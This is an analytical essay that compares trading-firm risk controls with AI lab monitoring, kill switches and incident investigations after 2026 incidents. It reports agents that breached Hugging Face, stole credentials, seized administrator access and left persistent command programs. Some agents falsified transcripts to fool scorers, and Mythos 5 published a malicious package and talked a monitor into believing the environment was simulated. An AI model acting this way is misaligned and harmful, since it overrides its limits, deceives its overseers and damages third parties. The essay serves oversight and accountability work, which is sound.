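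It's also hard to know how much such a monitor misses. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, and some they hadn't. This is a weak test, because employees report only what they notice. A better test would use misbehaviour designed to escape the monitor, and OpenAI called such testing a high priority.

The monitor is less independent than a trading firm's risk staff. The monitor and the agents were both OpenAI models, so it might share their blind spots, and a model that was hiding something might not report another copy of itself. OpenAI responds that most of the misbehaviour it sees comes from agents that are too eager to complete a task, and that it checks each session with several monitors, including older models. An older model is probably more independent, but it may be less able to follow what a newer one is doing.

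### From the monitor to a person

The 99.9 percent figure left out the training runs and tests in which the agents learned to use the message board and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had focused its monitoring on coding rather than research. RTS 6, by contrast, covers all of a firm's algorithmic trading.

After the attack, OpenAI extended the monitoring to reinforcement learning and to tests of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages someone at any hour. If staff can't rule out a real problem in those cases, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

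The 30 minutes start when the monitor flags the problem, whereas a trading firm's five seconds start with the event itself. A lab's full delay therefore also includes the time the monitor takes to detect the problem. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR researcher Rein (2026) cites an OpenAI case in which detection was fairly quick. The monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

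Even half an hour can be too long to wait for a notification. On July 11, agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 4:38 a.m. UTC. By 5:04, they had posted working credentials for Hugging Face's systems on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could find them. A notification about the extraction could have met OpenAI's goal and still arrived after the credentials were posted. But the agents needed another 11 hours before they could run their own commands on the servers, so someone who acted on the notification could have prevented most of the damage.

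A fast alert doesn't help if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, how serious each kind is and which teams must join the response. The rules will cover attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. With such rules in place in June, staff might have told OpenAI's leaders about the message board.

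### What the new monitor might have caught

OpenAI estimates in hindsight that if its new monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents explicitly discussed even their attempts at deception in their reasoning.

But OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for when it made the estimate. It also didn't say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised over the same days. According to METR, the ExploitGym tests involved tens of thousands of agents, all of which were supposed to be attacking something. If 20,000 agents ran and the monitor wrongly flagged one percent of them, staff would have 200 false alerts. Checking them at half an hour each would take 100 hours, and staff might start dismissing alerts the way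 Citigroup's traders dismissed pop-ups.

Staff could reduce this problem by looking first where trouble is most likely. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board.

The timing also leaves room for doubt. The first agent reached the internet just after midnight on July 8, more than three days before the first data left Hugging Face. If the page had come only a little over a day before the breach, agents would already have had internet access for about two days.

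### Agents that falsify the record

A monitor that reads session records depends on those records being accurate. Knight's router didn't alter its records to hide its mistakes, but some of OpenAI's agents did. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record step by step what each agent did and thought. It found clear evidence that at least 96 of them, or about 7 percent, contained entries that didn't match what the agent had done or what the computer had returned.

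The false entries that METR found were small and looked like tests. One made a command appear to have printed the wrong word. METR warned that it might have missed more sophisticated cases. The AI model it used to search the transcripts missed several known false entries, including some by the agent that started the main message board. At least a fifth of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier counts with looser criteria put the share at around half.

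In the cases METR saw, the agents' falsifications were aimed at the automated scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but people who investigate an incident read the same transcripts, so the falsifications can mislead them too.

OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. But METR found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied, and thought a scorer would have read transcripts like these. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

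### Records the agent can't reach

Labs should keep their records where agents can't alter them. Some of OpenAI's agents found logs in their working environment that they could edit or delete, but realised that the real record was kept elsewhere. Others looked for ways to remove earlier entries from their transcripts, and METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by July 13. Keeping the record out of the agents' reach appears to have protected its existing entries.

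Preventing agents from editing the record didn't guarantee that new entries were true. Some agents gained control of part of the system that carried out their commands, and the record then received false information. Similarly, a trading firm could protect its router's log from editing and still have a log that repeats the router's mistakes. A drop copy avoids this because the venue writes this second record at the point where the order takes effect.

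A lab can do something similar by recording what agents do at points their traffic has to pass through. If a transcript lists 40 connections to other machines and the network gateway recorded 43, someone should investigate the other three. OpenAI's alerts of June 27 and July 19 both came from security tools that monitored activity on its systems and didn't depend on the transcripts being accurate. OpenAI is adding more of these tools, including sensors on the machines that host the agents and tripwires, which are decoys that an agent has no good reason to touch. It is also adding automated probes that regularly check whether the alarms work.

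These records must also be out of the agents' reach. The package store could have provided an independent record of many of the agents' requests, but the agents gained administrator rights over it. Rein argues that labs should treat the systems that record and display agents' behaviour as critical to security, and should treat transcripts as untrusted input, since a transcript may contain text meant to mislead the model or person reading it. Outside testers have already found gaps in labs' defences. Rein, for example, identified several weaknesses while working inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

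Network records are useful for fewer things than a trading venue's records. A gateway can count an agent's connections, but it can't show whether a change to training code was an improvement or sabotage. When an agent acts outside the lab, whoever it affects may have the best independent record. In July, that record was Hugging Face's log of the attack, but the two companies didn't start comparing evidence until a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

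### Written reasoning as evidence

Labs can read an AI's chain of thought, a kind of evidence that trading firms don't have. A router's log shows what the router did, but staff have to work out why. OpenAI's agents often wrote down their reasons. METR noted that agents that worked hard to falsify their actions didn't seem to try to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen the reasoning too. METR isn't sure why, but one possible reason it gives is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, so the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it.

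Labs may not be able to rely on this for long. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons to expect this. The researchers studied how well models can reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they do write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning silently. Later reinforcement learning could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. Monitors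 would then have to rely more on the record of actions, which OpenAI's agents had already learned to falsify.

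## Stopping a running system

A fault can keep causing damage after a monitor detects it, until a person or an automated control stops the system. Trading firms stop their systems with a kill switch. Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, which are those a trading venue has received but not yet matched.

### What the switch cancels

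When the capital check stopped the invented firm's faulty router, the firm owned 96,000 unwanted shares and had 13 orders for another 3,900 waiting at the venue. If someone now pulls the kill switch, the firm's systems block new orders, since otherwise the router could replace the old ones as fast as the firm cancelled them. They also send the venue a cancellation for each of the 13. The venue confirms which orders it cancelled and reports any that it matched before the message arrived. The firm ends up with between 96,000 and 99,900 shares, and the switch doesn't sell any of them.

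A firm can use the switch on a single algorithm, trader, desk or client, or on the whole firm. To stop only one algorithm, it has to know which orders came from that algorithm. This is one reason RTS 6 requires firms to trace every order to its source. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm with several trading systems to combine switches with written procedures instead of having one button for all of them, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset.

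Firms must also check each year that the switch works under heavy load. They test their systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. This is sensible because a firm is most likely to need the switch when a fault is flooding its systems with orders.

### Who can pull it

RTS 6 lets the firm decide who operates the switch. Compliance staff must always have access to it or be able to reach someone who does. But access is of little use without clear guidance on when to use the switch, and Knight's technology team had no such guidance.

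Some switches work automatically. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, includes cancel-on-disconnect, which withdraws a firm's waiting orders if its connection to the venue fails. Other switches stop a strategy when its losses exceed a set limit. Knight had these in 2012 for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, according to a footnote in the SEC's order.

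Knight's router had no such protection. The account that collected its unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened when it was exceeded. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at the account's limit could therefore have acted within about a second.

Trading venues also have switches, which still work when a firm's own systems have failed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues to be able to cancel a member's waiting orders if the member asks and can't delete them itself, if the venue's list of orders contains mistaken duplicates, or if the venue or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

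An AI lab has no equivalent of a trading venue that can stop its agents for it. Hugging Face could block OpenAI's agents from its servers, but it couldn't end the tests that had produced them.

### The five-second pause of May 6, 2010

A venue can also pause trading for everyone. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. Share prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. in New York, shares and stock-index futures fell more than another five percent in a few minutes. Within days, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, began to reconstruct the crash.

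The pause came in the E-mini, a future that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) explains that many traders had left stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell when the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and trigger another. The Chicago exchange CME had software that paused trading before such a chain could move the price more than six points.

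The software halted trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. When trading resumed, buyers were offering 1,056.50. The price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner.

A recovery after a pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it, and CME had an interest in crediting its own software. But the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, an official panel that included the economists Robert Engle and Joseph Stiglitz, also concluded that the pause had worked. Its *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) explains that the pause gave electronic buy orders time to arrive.

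The committee was less sure that five seconds would be enough in other circumstances. Only programs can respond that fast, and on May 6 many firms' programs had shut themselves down until senior staff could review the situation and restart them. Each shutdown may have been prudent for the firm, but together they left fewer buyers in a falling market. If the same thing happened in futures during a panic over real news, buyers might need much longer to return. The committee suggested adding a longer pause in case buyers didn't return during the short one.

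Long halts also have problems. Under the rules at the time, a ten percent fall in the Dow Jones index before 2 p.m. would have closed the US stock markets for an hour. The committee worried that this could add to the uncertainty it was meant to reduce, and suggested a first halt as short as ten minutes. It also criticised the five-minute pauses that exchanges had introduced for single shares after the crash. One mistaken trade could trigger a pause, which then stopped everyone from trading in that share even if buyers had already returned.

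A halt may also cover only part of the market. On May 6, the New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in some shares while other venues kept trading normally. Some people told the regulators that this made prices fall further, because sell orders went to venues with fewer buyers. Others thought it had given buyers time to enter the market. The preliminary report didn't settle the dispute.

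When a market pauses, other traders can supply the missing orders and correct the price without anyone working out what went wrong. Nobody outside a lab will correct a paused agent. If the lab restarts the agent after five seconds without a review, the agent will probably carry on with what it was doing.

### Half-built hedges

Stopping can also cost a firm money. Suppose a stock-index future is slightly expensive compared with the shares in the index. The firm sells $10 million of the future and starts buying $10 million of the shares, so that moves in the whole market will barely affect it. Someone triggers the kill switch when the firm has bought only $6 million of the shares. If the market then rises two percent, the firm loses $200,000 on the future and gains $120,000 on the shares, for a net loss of $80,000.

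The firm now has to buy the remaining shares or buy back some of the futures. Its staff therefore need a way to trade by hand while the switch keeps the algorithm off. Withdrawing all of a large firm's orders at once can also disrupt the market for other traders, so ESMA recommends gradual procedures.

Pausing is usually less risky for a lab than for a trading firm. An agent stopped halfway through rewriting a file may leave a mess, but the file won't get harder to repair while someone decides what to do. A lab can also save a training run and resume it later. Stopping every model at once would be riskier, because that would also turn off the AI models that monitor agents' sessions.

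### What a minute of delay costs

Knight's losses give a rough idea of what it costs to hesitate. Dividing them by the length of the incident gives:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

At that rate, stopping the router after one minute would have cost Knight about $10 million, and stopping it after 20 minutes about $204 million.

These figures are probably too high, because the loss didn't build up evenly. Knight lost the money on the positions it was left holding, and a larger position usually gets a worse price for each share when the firm has to sell it in a hurry. The fault also spread from one server to all eight partway through. A simple alternative is to assume that the loss per share grew in proportion to the position. If the position itself grew steadily, the total loss after *t* minutes would be:

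$460 million × (*t* ÷ 45)²

| Time until Knight stops the router | Loss at an even rate | Loss if each share costs more as the position grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $91 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

Either way, more than half of the loss came after the twentieth minute. Knight could have avoided most of the loss even with a response that was slow by trading standards, if it had stopped the router before looking for the cause. Someone could have disconnected the router within a minute, which was too little time to diagnose the fault.

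The damage during OpenAI's delays came in large steps, so it can't be expressed as an amount per minute. On July 19, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI's timeline lists no new break-in for the first two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Then agents used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they took full control of the machine running the package store, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. Stopping the runs at 14:30 would have prevented all of this, but stopping them at 15:00 would have been too late to protect the secrets.

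### How OpenAI stopped its systems

Stopping those runs was only the start. OpenAI took another ten days to shut down every copy of the models involved that it has reported finding:

| Date in July 2026 | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 | Blocked all new ExploitGym runs |
| By 23 | Reported that all work using the research model's family had shut down, and locked the models' weights |
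| 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 | Found another saved version from the same family, which had seen little use, and shut it down |

OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop on July 25 if all the work had shut down by July 23. The earlier report may have been wrong, or it may not have covered the derived models.

OpenAI probably spent some of this time deciding what to do rather than doing it. On July 20, it knew that the test was dangerous but was still learning which models were responsible and how far they had got. Blocking the test first was reasonable, but the model that had attacked Hugging Face could have been running elsewhere in the company for several more days.

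The version that turned up on July 29 is more worrying, because it suggests that OpenAI lacked a complete list of its copies. Just as a trading firm traces each order to the algorithm that placed it, a lab needs to know where every saved version of a model is running, including any models trained from it. Otherwise it can decide to stop a model and still leave a version of it running.

OpenAI is building tools to stop tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. This would come close to ESMA's standard that one decision can withdraw any subset of orders. But the tools need to be out of the agents' reach. On July 19, agents had administrator control of the cluster they were running on, and one had replaced a session on a test machine with its own. Agents with that much control might be able to interfere with a command to stop them.

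### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has also shifted the burden of proof to those who want to keep a system running. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the staff on call may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If this rule had applied to the security alert of July 19, a pause would have been due by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. Half an hour would have been far too long at Knight, because it would have cost the firm about $307 million by the even-rate calculation.

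It's less clear that the rule would have changed the decision on June 27. The responders knew the suspicious scanning was real and still advised that the run could continue. They might have called the alert false because it came from a hacking test. For the rule to work, "false" has to mean that the activity didn't happen or stayed within its permitted limits, not just that someone can plausibly explain it.

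OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it has paged don't respond within a short time. As with cancel-on-disconnect, a lack of response triggers the stop. This would help at night or on a weekend, when someone may sleep through a page, but not if the person on call answered promptly and made the wrong decision.

OpenAI plans to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify other companies and approve a restart. Restart approval is especially important because OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity tests in early July, then resumed them within two days. A kill switch can't protect anyone if the company turns the system back on before it understands the failure. Since the attack, OpenAI has reviewed each type of work separately before allowing the models back, and it did not automatically let even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests resume.

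### What a stop can't undo

Knight still owned its unwanted shares after it stopped the router. OpenAI's agents also left behind things that could keep causing problems after the agents were stopped. On July 11, one agent installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and carried them out. If OpenAI had stopped all its agents that night, the program would have kept running and accepting commands from anyone who could write to the dataset. A trading firm can withdraw its waiting orders from a venue, but OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face's help to remove the program.

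Credentials can also outlast the agents that obtained them. On July 9, agents got year-long access codes for the package store. Other agents left a secret signing key and a program for forging administrator passes in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read. On July 19, agents running on a different internal-only model found the key and the program, forged a new pass and regained administrator access, which stopping the first model wouldn't have prevented.

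A lab's kill switch therefore has to include much more clean-up than cancelling orders. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the package store that the agents had used for messages. They also shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started on the cluster. The agents had posted data copied from Hugging Face publicly, and someone may have downloaded it before it was deleted.

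### The pressure to keep running

Trading firms often have a financial reason to use the kill switch. Each extra minute that morning cost Knight millions of dollars, so its shareholders and its regulator both wanted the trading stopped. A trader may still hesitate, because stopping a strategy means giving up its profits and admitting a mistake, but a firm with a runaway algorithm has little to gain by waiting.

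A lab, by contrast, may have too little incentive to pause if other companies would bear most of the damage. Suppose a half-hour pause idles 20,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, for a total of $30,000. If the pause could prevent $10 million of damage, it is worthwhile when the chance of an incident is above 0.3 percent. But if $9.9 million of that damage would fall on another company, a lab that counted only its own $100,000 loss would pause only if the chance were above 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real, as Hugging Face had no way of telling OpenAI to stop.

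Idle chips may be the smallest loss from a pause. After the attack, OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning runs for weeks and delayed its next model while its competitors kept working. An engineer who pauses a run over an ambiguous alert knows the pause could lead to a similar delay, whereas the harm from letting the run continue may never be discovered. OpenAI's 30-minute rule should make the pause easier to defend, since the engineer no longer has to prove that something is wrong. It would help more if OpenAI also published how often its staff pause runs and how often someone overrules them.

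## Investigating failures and publishing what was found

Outsiders know about Knight's missed server and unread emails because the SEC can demand a firm's records and question its staff under oath. Knight could negotiate a settlement, but it couldn't choose the investigators' questions or keep relevant documents from them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited outside investigators and had a say in what they could ask, see and publish.

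### What the SEC required of Knight

The SEC announced its case in October 2013, more than 14 months after the failure. It fined Knight $12 million, censured the firm, ordered it not to break the rules again and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

The fine was less than three percent of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have added much to the firm's motivation to prevent another failure. The consultant probably mattered more, because a fine wouldn't fix the flaw in Knight's own reviews. Those reviews had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended, which overlooks controls a firm lacks, such as a comparison of the orders entering Knight's router with those leaving it. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said firms must look at every component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

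When the SEC published its findings on what went wrong at Knight, every other broker had a chance to learn from them, but not all did. Merrill Lynch's mistaken orders kept disrupting the market until mid-2014, months after the findings came out.

The SEC's pace would also be a problem in AI. An investigation of the Hugging Face attack that took 14 months would end in September 2027, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

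### Trading before telling

A company usually learns of its own mistake before outsiders understand it, and can use that time to benefit itself. On August 16, 2013, faulty software at Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, sent orders to buy 23.4 billion yuan of shares for the firm's own account. The Shanghai exchange filled 7.27 billion yuan of them, worth about $1.2 billion, and its main index jumped more than five percent within minutes. Other investors could not know that a software fault was responsible. Everbright sold index futures and funds in the early afternoon to protect itself against a fall in prices, and only then announced the error.

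A firm that has bought too much should normally reduce its risk, but the people who bought from Everbright didn't know why prices had risen. The China Securities Regulatory Commission announced two weeks later that these sales were insider trading. It confiscated the 87 million yuan that Everbright had made or avoided losing, fined the firm five times that amount, and banned four executives from the securities industry for life.

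A lab is unlikely to trade on news of a break-in, but it could secure its own systems and prepare a public statement before warning the victim, whose systems would still accept the stolen credentials. OpenAI did well here once it understood what had happened. It asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials on the day it found them, and disclosed its own role a day later.

### Six days at OpenAI

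A day before METR agreed terms with OpenAI, it described what a good investigation would look like. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading these investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

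The investigators would establish what the agents were trying to do, whether they deceived people, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to its cause in training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove that cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

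OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the ExploitGym test had itself contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was fair because so many of the tasks were impossible, although blaming the test also takes some of the blame off the model.

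The team got much less than METR's proposal had asked for:

| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Causes in training were out of scope |
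| Spend weeks or months on a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said it had locked the research model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This precaution was sensible, but it ruled out some of the most informative experiments, such as putting the model back in a similar situation and changing one condition at a time. The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The agents' later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster happened outside the dates they covered.

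The team's first visit lasted two days and was supposed to be its only one. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, covering most of the agents that had used the main message board. The researchers had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a phase of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. That agent had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, so if the researchers had written their report after the first visit, they would have misunderstood one of the board's main organisers.

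### Sol reads the transcripts

Nobody could have read all the material in six days. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text. Even one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours at 250 words a minute. If every transcript were that long, reading them all would take:

1,300 × 50 = 65,000 hours

The reading would have taken more than 30 years of full-time work, so the team gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

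Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code for a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers then asked another Sol agent to review the case. It suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the plan.

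METR noticed no case in which Sol lied, but wasn't confident that it would have detected one. A model from another developer would have been a useful check. To keep the transcripts confidential, the team could perhaps have run one with publicly available weights on OpenAI's own computers.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR marked the important cuts and said OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. The team also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

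Critics argued that no other industry would call this investigation independent. OpenAI controlled the access and could cut the text, and if it disliked the result, it could refuse to invite the researchers next time. The critics thought OpenAI got credit for an outside investigation without the scrutiny that should come with one. One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require outside investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents.

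The report contains some of the best evidence for this criticism. In a footnote, the team acknowledged that it worried its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This worry affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although it stood by its substantive claims. METR nevertheless called the exercise "an excellent precedent", and praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way and for providing more data when they asked.

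The critics are right that the inquiry wasn't independent in the way the SEC's was. But it produced findings that OpenAI had little reason to want. It contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the attack and found falsified entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied.

METR's report also filled gaps in OpenAI's 37-page post-mortem, published the same day. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and real examples of their messages. METR summarised the instructions and quoted several messages. Without its report, the public would know far less about why the agents acted as they did. But the report sets a weak precedent, because another lab could offer the same narrow terms and cite METR's praise for them.

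### Anthropic corrects its first account

Anthropic first investigated itself, and on July 30 it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident. The AI agents that searched the transcripts in July had missed some of them, and staff found these in August while collecting material for an investigation by METR. One recorded a break-in from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

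Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems around them were simulated. By September, it thought it had trusted the models' stated beliefs too much.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. To test whether Mythos 5 had really believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic restarted it from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it could see. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed the behavior to recklessness and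 to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The researchers at OpenAI couldn't run experiments like these on the locked research model. Anthropic could also test whether newer models behaved better. In a replica of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the test can't show how often they would attack real systems.

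Another of Anthropic's tests showed that a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning after a session, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's arguments persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic tried to trace the biased reasoning to its origin in training and found no single cause, but it did find that more alignment training reduced the behaviour on a separate test. The assessment is unusually self-critical, and Anthropic released the PyPI transcript so others could check its analysis of that case. But Anthropic chose which evidence to present and rated its own models. Its view that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it from one transcript.

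METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the same incidents is much closer to METR's proposal than its agreement with OpenAI was. The Anthropic agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. It allows METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with METR.

### Turning a cause into a repair

A post-mortem is most useful when it identifies a cause that could also lead to the next failure. If Knight had blamed only the technician who missed a server, it might have just added another item to a checklist, as it did in 2011. Identifying the missing check on the router's output is more useful, because adding that check would also limit the damage from other router faults.

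OpenAI treated its July outage as the result of a security hole in the package store. If it had asked why the agents tried to get out, it might have identified the impossible tasks and the training that had rewarded getting around obstacles. Those causes would still have led to trouble with a different package store.

The post-mortem should also name specific changes, so that someone can check whether the company made them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this after its own incident. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, revealed that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

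AISI promised to tighten its controls on internet access, monitor tests in real time and reconsider their design before resuming the riskiest ones. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made all three changes and discussed what remained to be done. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had supported this work, but readers still have to take AISI's word for much of it. Even so, a specific promise makes it easier to notice when an organisation breaks it. OpenAI has also described its repairs in some detail, but METR's terms didn't let the team assess them, and no regulator made OpenAI hire a consultant, whereas the SEC required Knight to hire one.

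AISI also investigated the model's behaviour. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test and found, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies, which a lab that studies only its own models would miss.

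On the same day, Anthropic, the model's developer, published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Having two organisations examine the same failure helps protect against either one's mistakes, especially when one of them doesn't sell the model.

### More access, more redactions

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. That rule addresses a possible conflict of interest, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access.

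METR's next two publications about Anthropic suggest that deeper access can leave investigators with more material they can't publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms and used only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing. METR saw far more for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted that assessment heavily. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

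Cotra (2026), one of the researchers who had worked at OpenAI, had already argued against relying on conclusions without the evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay from September, warned that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on "opaque judgment". The SEC could compare Knight's controls with a written rule and publish the facts behind each finding. An outside evaluator has no accepted standard to check an AI lab against, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If METR can publish only its conclusion about a risk, other researchers can't test its reasoning or use the evidence to work out what a standard should require.

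A lab has a legitimate reason to redact details that would help competitors. But it could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers would struggle to tell the difference. An outside body with access to the full evidence could settle disputes over redactions, as long as the lab couldn't overrule it.

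## Who inside the company can say no

Outside investigators usually arrive after the damage is done. To prevent it, someone inside the company has to be able to say no to a trader or researcher who wants to go ahead. Trading rules require firms to give some staff that job.

### Traders and the people who check them

*General organisational requirements*, the opening chapter of RTS 6, requires a firm to keep its trading desks separate from its risk control and compliance staff, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. This is an example of separation of duties, which means the person who carries out an action can't also approve it. Suppose a trader at the invented firm with the faulty router asks to raise the capital limit from $2 million to $20 million. A risk manager whose pay doesn't depend on the trade decides whether to approve the request. To raise the limit dishonestly, the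 trader would have to deceive or recruit the risk manager.

The second person also has to understand the request. RTS 6 requires risk and compliance staff to know enough about the firm's strategies to follow up alerts. The FCA's review of ten own-account firms found that compliance staff at some firms did this well, but at others they knew too little about the algorithms to challenge much. This problem is probably harder for labs, because the people who best understand a new model are often the ones who trained it.

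### The yearly review and the signature

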